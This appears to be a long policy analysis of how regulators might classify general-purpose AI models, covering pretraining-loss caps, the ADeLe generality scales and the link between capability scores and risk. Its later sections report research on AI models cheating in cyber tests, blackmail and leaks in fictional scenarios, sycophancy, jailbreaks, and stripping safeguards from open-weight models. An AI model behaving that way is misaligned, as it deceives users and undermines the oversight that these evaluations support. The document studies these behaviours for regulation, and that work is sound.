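The size of the break is uncertain because there are few models and the steep part covers less than a year. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from about four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how METR fits the trend.

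Part of the pattern could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can fit more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it should, and the trend before 2026 would look flatter than it was. The tokenizer change can't explain the whole break, though, because it came almost two years earlier.

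A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months, with plenty of spare compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation that others have to beat.

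Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. After Anthropic published its own curve, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier period, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was recovering from an unusually bad stretch, the rate of 0.156 a year is a poor basis for predicting when its loss will reach 0.70, because a company can use up a backlog of research only once.

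### Two accelerations that don't coincide

If lower loss makes models more capable, the capability indices should also have sped up in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index shows a break in its trend at that point.

The capability indices had started rising faster two years earlier. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months around that time, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation on each question, and trained them to reason in writing before answering. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely reflected these changes. Mowshowitz reads the published values as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On the public index, however, GPT-5.2 scores almost 24 points higher than even GPT-4o.

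Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ not only in how well they predict text but also in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem at length. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark results while the loss stays almost the same. If OpenAI's models have relied on the two factors in different proportions over time, loss can improve faster than before while the indices continue on their earlier trend. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

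The indices may also be too imprecise to show a recent break, since they are least certain for the newest models. More results on difficult tests could eventually reveal an acceleration in 2026, but that wouldn't help explain why capability rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely changed.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by adjusting how they train a model or the format in which they evaluate it. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

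The evidence for the missing gains consists of models with similar losses and very different scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
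| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. The size of that gap depends partly on how the scale is spaced, but the order of the models does not, and loss and capability rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index, which is well outside the usual margin of error.

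Lower pretraining loss probably did make GPT-4.5 more capable, since it scores ten points higher than GPT-4o in the table without having been trained to reason at length. Applying o3's later training to GPT-4.5's base model might have produced a better model than either. Loss is more informative about what later training could achieve than about what the finished model can do.

Kaplan's concern about incentives is harder to test because no such cap has existed, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers who could not train a better base model would still have their computers and researchers, and would use both to get more out of the base models they had. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to obtain the reward in ways its developer didn't intend. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

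Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. According to oaoage, Kaplan also describes the available evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Because any index of overall capability depends on the choice of tests, the proposal brings back the problem that loss was meant to avoid.

### Why 0.70 means different things in different laboratories

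Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves look alike, but Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only their shapes can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Each measures loss on its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than the other's.

The difference in units comes from the tokenizers. A short technical introduction, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that one can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 130 for the whole passage. One tokenizer divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 195:

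| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the passage | 130 | 130 |
| Number of tokens | 130 | 195 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Model B would cross a limit of 0.68 per token and model A would be far from it, although they are equally good. The problem also arises with real models. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

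An analyst can fix the difference in units by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens, which gives A and B the same value. A shared test text would deal with the difference in data, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce one fairly easily.

Even so, the text must be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison, or some models will have seen it. It also has to stay secret, or developers will train on it, deliberately or by accident. The regulator would therefore have to replace it regularly and run the reference model again on each new text, as with a benchmark. The regulator would also need access to the base models. Companies generally sell only the finished model, whose predictions later training has changed, so an outsider can't measure the loss without their help.

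A shared text would also not prevent manipulation. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to see whether its predictions suddenly improve.

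In some cases it would be unclear whether a developer was cheating. Larsen and colleagues mention companies that train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, instead of predicting only the next token. Such a company might have good technical reasons for this, but its loss would no longer be comparable to its competitors'.

The type of text used to measure loss seems to matter less than one might expect. Ord also objected that OpenAI measured its loss on code, and that newer models train more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of a range of models on collections of web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The results correlated strongly across the three collections but less consistently across the nine datasets within them, so a shared test text should draw on several sources.

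### How much do models improve at the same loss?

Ivanov's main purpose was to find out how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. The answer determines how much a cap could slow progress, and how soon a loss threshold would go out of date. The study used open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. It covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text written after all of them had been trained, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted an equation of the form

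index value = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c gives the yearly gain for models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Models with the same loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval: 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies too, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

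The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the index values. Loss and release date together are therefore a good guide to these models' capability, although Ivanov fitted and tested the equation on the same 19 models. The result also implies that models at a fixed loss threshold become steadily more capable over time. A model with the same loss as the reference model but released two years later would be about 14 points more capable.

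Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, particularly if a cap left later training and extra computation per answer as the only ways to improve. The estimate may be too low for that situation, because OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about a year with almost no change in loss. Much of that gain came from the move to reasoning models. Ivanov's sample doesn't capture that change because every model in it already reasons. A developer can make the move only once, but the gain shows that a leading developer can improve at fixed loss about three times as fast as the open-weight average.

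The sample is also small, and several models come from the same few developers. When Ivanov used only one laboratory's models, the estimate changed more noticeably, though 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing from the sample because it was too large for the computer that ran the tests.

### Pacing and identification

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assessed using loss to slow AI down. They considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss than today's for at least a few months, and judged that it would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

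Besides manipulation, Larsen and colleagues worry mainly about what they call overhang. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in large runs. Those methods could leak to other developers, and a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit progress in pretraining methods as well. They also think that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the cap, because even an incomplete delay is useful and because companies could add further limits once they had agreed on one. They want a reasonable third party to decide disputes, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for.

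A measure with most of these faults can still be useful for pacing. Each company could apply a limit to its own models, measured on its own text, so loss values wouldn't have to be comparable across companies. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the change in loss from one model to the next within the same family matters most at first. A cap that ignored reinforcement learning would slow progress less than its supporters hoped, but would probably still slow it.

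Classification under the EU AI Act requires comparing models from different developers by the capabilities they have when they reach the market. If the Commission had used GPT-4.5's loss as its threshold in 2025, o3 would not have qualified as high-impact. With GPT-5.2's loss as the threshold at the end of that year, GPT-4, by then almost three years old, would have nearly qualified. Loss would also be useless for judging companies that modify someone else's model, because reinforcement learning can transform an open-weight model without changing the base model's loss.

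Loss is most useful to a regulator as an early warning. A base model that predicts text as well as the leading developers' base models deserves attention even if it used little compute, since later training could make it much stronger. But an unremarkable loss doesn't show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. OpenAI could have cited such a loss for o3, despite o3's strong capabilities.

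## Can a score show that a model is general?

Generality, the first of the three things that recital 111 wants predicted, is also part of the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3, which requires competence in a wide range of distinct tasks. It depends on how evenly a model performs across fields as well as how well, and an average hides the difference. Suppose testers measure two invented models in four fields, on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit:

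| | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If 4 is a strong result, model A is strong everywhere, while model B is excellent in two fields and poor in the others. Both would fall on the same side of a threshold based on the average. The combined score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because it is a sum with nearly equal weights. Even scores alone aren't enough either, since a model that scores 1 in every field is even but poor in all of them.

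### Four cognitive domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another of the outside studies in the JRC collection, propose a way to test for generality. They start from a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI, which other researchers had adapted from a theory of human intelligence, and keep the four domains they consider most important:

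- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples or instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They accept that other selections would be defensible. Their selection leaves out planning, social understanding and the ability to judge one's own confidence. It also has no separate domain for knowledge, and that omission matters.

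The procedure first excludes any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. It then tests the remaining models in each domain, using whichever form they handle best, such as text or speech. Burden and colleagues reject simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easy their answers are to guess. They recommend a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) instead.

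### How ADeLe measures ability

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates the questions before it rates the model.

1. **Rate each question.** There are 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object that was moved in their absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
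2. **Test the model and sort the results.** For each level of a scale, the analyst keeps only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale. A failure is then more likely to come from the demand in question.
3. **Fit a curve.** The model's success rate usually falls along an S-shaped curve as the demand rises. Its ability is the level at which the curve predicts 50% success.
4. **Repeat for every scale.** The 18 results form the model's ability profile.

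Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. The ability estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a score from principal component analysis or the Epoch index. A legal threshold on such a scale would mean the same thing after new models appeared.

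The scale is weakest at the top, because the collection has very few good questions above level 5. Zhou and colleagues fit the curves by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight. Any ability score above 5 therefore depends heavily on that artificial point. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, already exceeds 5 on average in the four domains, so the method needs harder questions before it can distinguish between the leading models of 2026.

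### Does it predict success on new tasks?

Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. The program's only inputs were the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers compared each program with a language model they had fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text.

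The table gives a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Using the ratings | Using the text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
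| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings have little or no advantage except on questions from a new benchmark, the case that matters most for generality. On those questions, the estimated probabilities also stay more realistic, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the text-based method.

However, the predictions get worse on new benchmarks for the kind of model that regulators care about. The figure for o1 falls from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's falls only from 0.88 to 0.83. Even on familiar tasks, ADeLe reached 0.85 or more for only five of the 15 models, although Burden and colleagues write that it "routinely" did so. The program also learns from each model's results on thousands of questions, so its success is more direct evidence for the question ratings than for the single 50% figure that a legal test would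 use.

### From four scores to one verdict

Burden and colleagues consider three ways to average the domain scores. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, penalises weak domains. The harmonic mean penalises them more:

harmonic mean = 4 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄)

Model A's arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all 4. Model B's are 4, about 3.5 and 3, so the harmonic mean separates the two models most clearly.

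Another option is to set a pass mark in each domain and require a minimum number of passes. With a pass mark of 4, model B passes in two domains. Burden and colleagues mention two passes as a possible minimum in one place and three in another. Model B would count as general only if the minimum were two.

For real models, the choice of average makes little difference:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
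|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.56 |

Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that the arithmetic mean may be good enough. But all 15 models they tested are language models, most with fairly balanced abilities, and none resembles model B. The results can't show that the arithmetic mean is safe to use for specialised models, where it would be misleading.

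The threshold matters much more than the type of average. With the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models pass at 3.0, four pass at 4.0 and only o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of about 4.0, partly because it would include GPT-4o, which most people would consider general-purpose. However, GPT-4o scores only 3.90 in their table, so it would fall short of 4.0.

A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from R1, would pass the test. The test has no knowledge domain, which probably explains much of this odd result. Zhou and colleagues found that training models to reason at length raises their scores for logic and mathematics, while knowledge depends mostly on size and is lower in small, distilled models. A test of generality that leaves out knowledge will therefore favour small reasoning models over larger models that know more.

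A score of 4.0 is also hard to interpret. Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level-3 question and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. Confirming the level-5 rate directly would take about 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. The result would depend on whether the comparison group was the general public or people with relevant training. Burden and colleagues have not yet done this calibration, and they leave the choice of threshold to the authorities.

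### Do correlated scores reveal a general ability?

If a single general ability explained all of a model's results, regulators would hardly need separate domains, because any reasonably broad test would reveal it. Researchers have looked for one using factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis. It is used to identify a few hidden variables that explain many correlated scores, and it allows for error in each test.

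Kearns describes two early studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second.

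*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts more factors, eight in total, including social and ethical judgment and faithful summarisation. It reports that extra parameters improve only one of them by much. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compares over 80 models on 37 benchmarks and finds that abilities which are similar in people don't necessarily correlate in models. This is a reason to be cautious about the four domains, because they come from a theory of human intelligence.

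Even a very strong general factor would not show that any particular model is general, because factor analysis describes how models in a group differ from one another. If every model scored exactly half as high in medicine as in law, the two scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variation, yet every model would be much weaker in medicine.

Correlation can also arise without a general ability. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Differences in model size can produce correlations in the same way. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the comprehension factor they identified had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

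When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so three-quarters of it remained. Some of that remainder may still come from scale, because the number of parameters doesn't reflect the amount of training data.

Kearns also argues that the general factor disappears once the analysis includes model size, but the cause seems to be the way the scores were rescaled. In a basic analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variation. After Kearns rescaled the scores to fit S-shaped curves and added model size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. This suggests that the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst chooses to scale the scores.

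*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* lists other sources of correlation. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for the same well-known benchmarks. Later models also tend to beat earlier ones at everything, so a sample covering several years will show strong correlations.

Benchmarks also overlap in the abilities they test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026, *Nature* version) checked whether 20 benchmarks measured what their makers intended. Each had to cover a wide range of difficulty in its target ability and require little of other abilities. None did both. The questions in a test of medical calculation, for instance, varied mainly in how much attention they required.

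The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such overlap is enough to produce what looks like general intelligence. Suppose performance depends on 1,000 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, or 70% of the skills each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. That correlation is close to what Ilić and Gignac found, although the example contains no general ability.

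The general factor may also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component explains 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, the second group has only four models, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. The decline is therefore only weak evidence that newer models have become more specialised.

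### Why the Commission chose compute

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use no capability score to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) says its outside experts' work informed these guidelines, but the Commission did not adopt the experts' test of generality. In a paper on the related term "foundation model", Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who include the two editors of the JRC collection, had also favoured a definition based on capabilities and standardised evaluation.

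The Commission thought it unfeasible to list the tasks a model must perform, and without such a list there is no obvious set of tests. Compute also fits the Act's wording. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as displaying significant generality, and training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Developers know before training how much compute they will use, whereas ADeLe needs a finished model, thousands of test questions and a threshold that nobody has agreed on.

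Even so, a larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it falls below the threshold. Another has 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts it well above the threshold.

The gap between the Commission's criterion and the JRC framework is much wider. The compute criterion can cover models with about a billion parameters. A threshold of 4.0 in the framework would exclude 11 of the 15 models tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023. The threshold would have to be much lower to match recital 98.

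Compute doesn't measure how evenly a model performs, so the condition on output has to serve as a proxy for breadth. The speech-transcription model in the Commission's example meets both conditions without being general. The first step of Burden and colleagues' procedure would exclude it without any scoring, because it can't take instructions for other tasks. A text model that follows instructions but does well in only one or two fields is harder to classify. A profile of separate scores would be more useful for such a model than compute or an average.

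## Does a capability score predict risk?

Recital 111 assumes that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. But several steps separate a model's score from any harm, and most depend on something other than general ability.

| Link in the chain | Question | What a general capability index shows |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | How well does the model do ordinary tasks? | Measures it directly |
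| Dangerous capability | How good is it at cyberattacks, work with pathogens or acting alone for long periods? | Indirect evidence, if these skills rise with general ability |
| Propensity | How readily does it help with harmful requests, or misbehave unprompted? | Little |
| Safeguards | How hard is it to get round refusals, filters and monitoring? | Little |
| Access and reach | Who can use or modify it, and how many people do? | Nothing |

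For deliberate misuse, a rough formula connects the links:

expected harm = U × m × s × k × H

U is the number of users, m the share who attempt something harmful, s the share of attempts that get past the model's refusals and other safeguards, k the extra chance of success that the model gives an attacker, and H the size of the harm. A general capability index mainly helps estimate k. Suppose two models attract equally many malicious users. One raises their chance of success by two percentage points but blocks 95% of attempts. The other raises it by only one point but blocks nothing, so its expected harm is ten times as large. The formula leaves out unintended harm. It also treats the factors as independent, although real attackers would look for the least protected model that was good enough.

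### From general ability to dangerous skills

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether hazardous knowledge rises with general ability. It used principal component analysis to combine 12 ordinary benchmarks into a general score for 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

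| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are strong, but the general score did no better than compute. Ren and colleagues knew or could estimate compute for 21 of the models. The sample also predates reasoning models, which have since weakened the link between compute and capability.

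The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, and such a wide range inflates correlations. If a general score and a dangerous skill have a linear correlation of 0.87 over the whole range, the correlation falls to about 0.40 among models whose general scores vary only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the line. A regulator deciding whether a model belongs with the leaders is comparing models within that narrower range.

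Knowing about attacks is also different from carrying them out. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested 17 models as agents on software repair and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The best of its six forecasting methods predicted a general score from the release date, then a benchmark result from that score. Its forecast for software repair in early 2026 was 55% with simple tools and 85% with better elicitation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared general scores with success in autonomous cyberattacks and found no simple linear relation. Several of the models with the highest general scores were not the best attackers.

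Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about 15 cyber benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). On Anthropic's general index, it was about five months ahead, so a general score would have provided a similar warning. But a general score would not have distinguished Opus 5 from Mythos 5, which differed in how often they produced working attacks.

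Even a dedicated cyber index covers only some of the skills an attacker needs. Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known weakness, and it found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, calls these "at best a proxy", because real operations are less clearly defined and face active defenders.

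In biology, the general trend is clear, but specialised training can move individual models away from it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a programming model scored 78% on WMDP's biology questions, while three open models of similar general capability scored 83% to 86%. A model trained heavily on biology could instead score higher than its general capability would suggest.

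The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions. The same generation of models still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish. Knowledge scores would have been a misleading measure of that practical skill.

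The link to autonomy looks strongest, since Epoch AI's general index predicted METR's time horizon well. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which single model is left out of the analysis. This is close to METR's estimate for software tasks. But measures that grow together over time may still differ on which of two models released in the same month is more dangerous.

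### Capable models don't reliably behave better

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with the general capability score.

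In tests of behaviour, however, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (the correlation between capability and avoiding this was −0.67) and somewhat easier to trick into harmful answers. A model can therefore become better at recognising misconduct without becoming less likely to engage in it.

Later work, mostly on models acting as agents, also separates capability from behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a measure of general knowledge with three outcomes in a small group of models. It then repeated the comparison for two of those outcomes in a larger group that included the first. Positive values mean that more knowledgeable models did better.

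| Outcome | Correlation in the first group | Correlation in the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Knowledge predicted fairly well whether a model completed its work, but poorly whether it behaved safely. The relationship between knowledge and safety also varied between groups, though this could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards unsafe actions in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. AISI found that every model in one set of cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, but that more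 capable models did not try more often when compared across developers.

The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability. In a comparison by AISI, scores on the science benchmark GPQA accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some took much more effort than others. An expert needed ten minutes to extract answers to biological misuse requests from one system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, after adjusting for general knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

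### Vanschoren's dual trigger

If general scores miss propensities and safeguards, a regulator could test for them directly. Vanschoren (2025) argues for this in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another outside study for the JRC. High capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and a model behind the frontier can still be willing and able to help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes a dual trigger that classifies models by a combination of general capability and harmful tendencies shown on safety benchmarks.

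"Combination" could mean that a model must meet both conditions or that meeting either is enough. Only the second reading fits the rest of the argument, because Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to catch models that capability tests miss. The second reading also fits Article 51 better, because high-impact capabilities are sufficient for classification under that article.

To limit costs, Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers:

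1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, plus efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated conversations. A model that scores below the capability threshold and raises no warning signs is generally exempt from further testing.
2. Models above the threshold, and any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure, take more demanding tests for specific dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

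Vanschoren proposes that an expert group set the threshold and the warning signs, and that benchmarks be reviewed about every six months. Vanschoren also considers adversarial testing by human experts (red-teaming) indispensable.

The first tier relies on tests for manipulation and loss of control, and Vanschoren describes the evaluation of both as being at an early stage. One example for manipulation is an OpenAI test in which one AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money, but it is unclear how well success at that predicts influence over people. Another is TruthfulQA, but its scores mostly tracked capability in Ren and colleagues' data, so using low scores as a trigger would tend to flag weak models. For loss of control, the example is METR's time horizon, which measures what a model can do alone rather than whether it would resist oversight.

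The first tier would also miss a model with modest general scores but unusual skill in biology, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field. A model missed this way would never take the weapons tests, even though it is the kind Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to find. Adding a short multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to the first tier would partly close this gap and take little compute.

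The regulator would also have to decide which safety benchmarks count. Wang and colleagues found that three of them ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, which tests how well a model judges other agents' behaviour. The benchmarks measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but one safety score can't stand in for another. AgentHarm also counts failed attempts as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

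### Behaviour is easier to change than capability

A safety benchmark measures how a model behaves when it is tested. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can train it further. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals a developer has trained into an open-weight model, and that users can switch off additional monitoring. An open-weight model could therefore pass a refusal test on release and fail it a week later while keeping almost all its capabilities.

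The same problem affects closed models to a lesser degree, because a developer can fix weaknesses in a model that runs on its own servers. Still, the jailbreaks AISI discovered extracted prohibited information almost as accurately as if the model had no safeguards. A developer can also retrain a model that failed a safety benchmark until it passes. If classification depended on that result, the model could leave the strictest class even though its dangerous capabilities had not changed.

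Capability is harder to remove, although developers can prevent a model from acquiring some of it. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models selectively reduced their dangerous capabilities, but the effect did not necessarily persist after fine-tuning. A low score on a dangerous capability may therefore also be temporary, especially if anyone can modify the model.

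A more lasting approach is to test dangerous capabilities with the safeguards turned off. The UK and US government institutes did this for the closed models they compared with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models as real but narrowing, though Kimi K3's overall score rested on a single benchmark. Because the comparison measures maximum capability, it understates the relative danger of an open model whose users can remove its safeguards while the closed models' safeguards stay in place.

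Behavioural tests are still needed to assess the risk of loss of control, because a model's own tendencies matter even when no attacker is involved. They also help in choosing safeguards. For classification, a bad result on a well-designed behavioural test is a reason to examine a model more closely, but a good result is a weak reason to exempt it.

### How many people use it?

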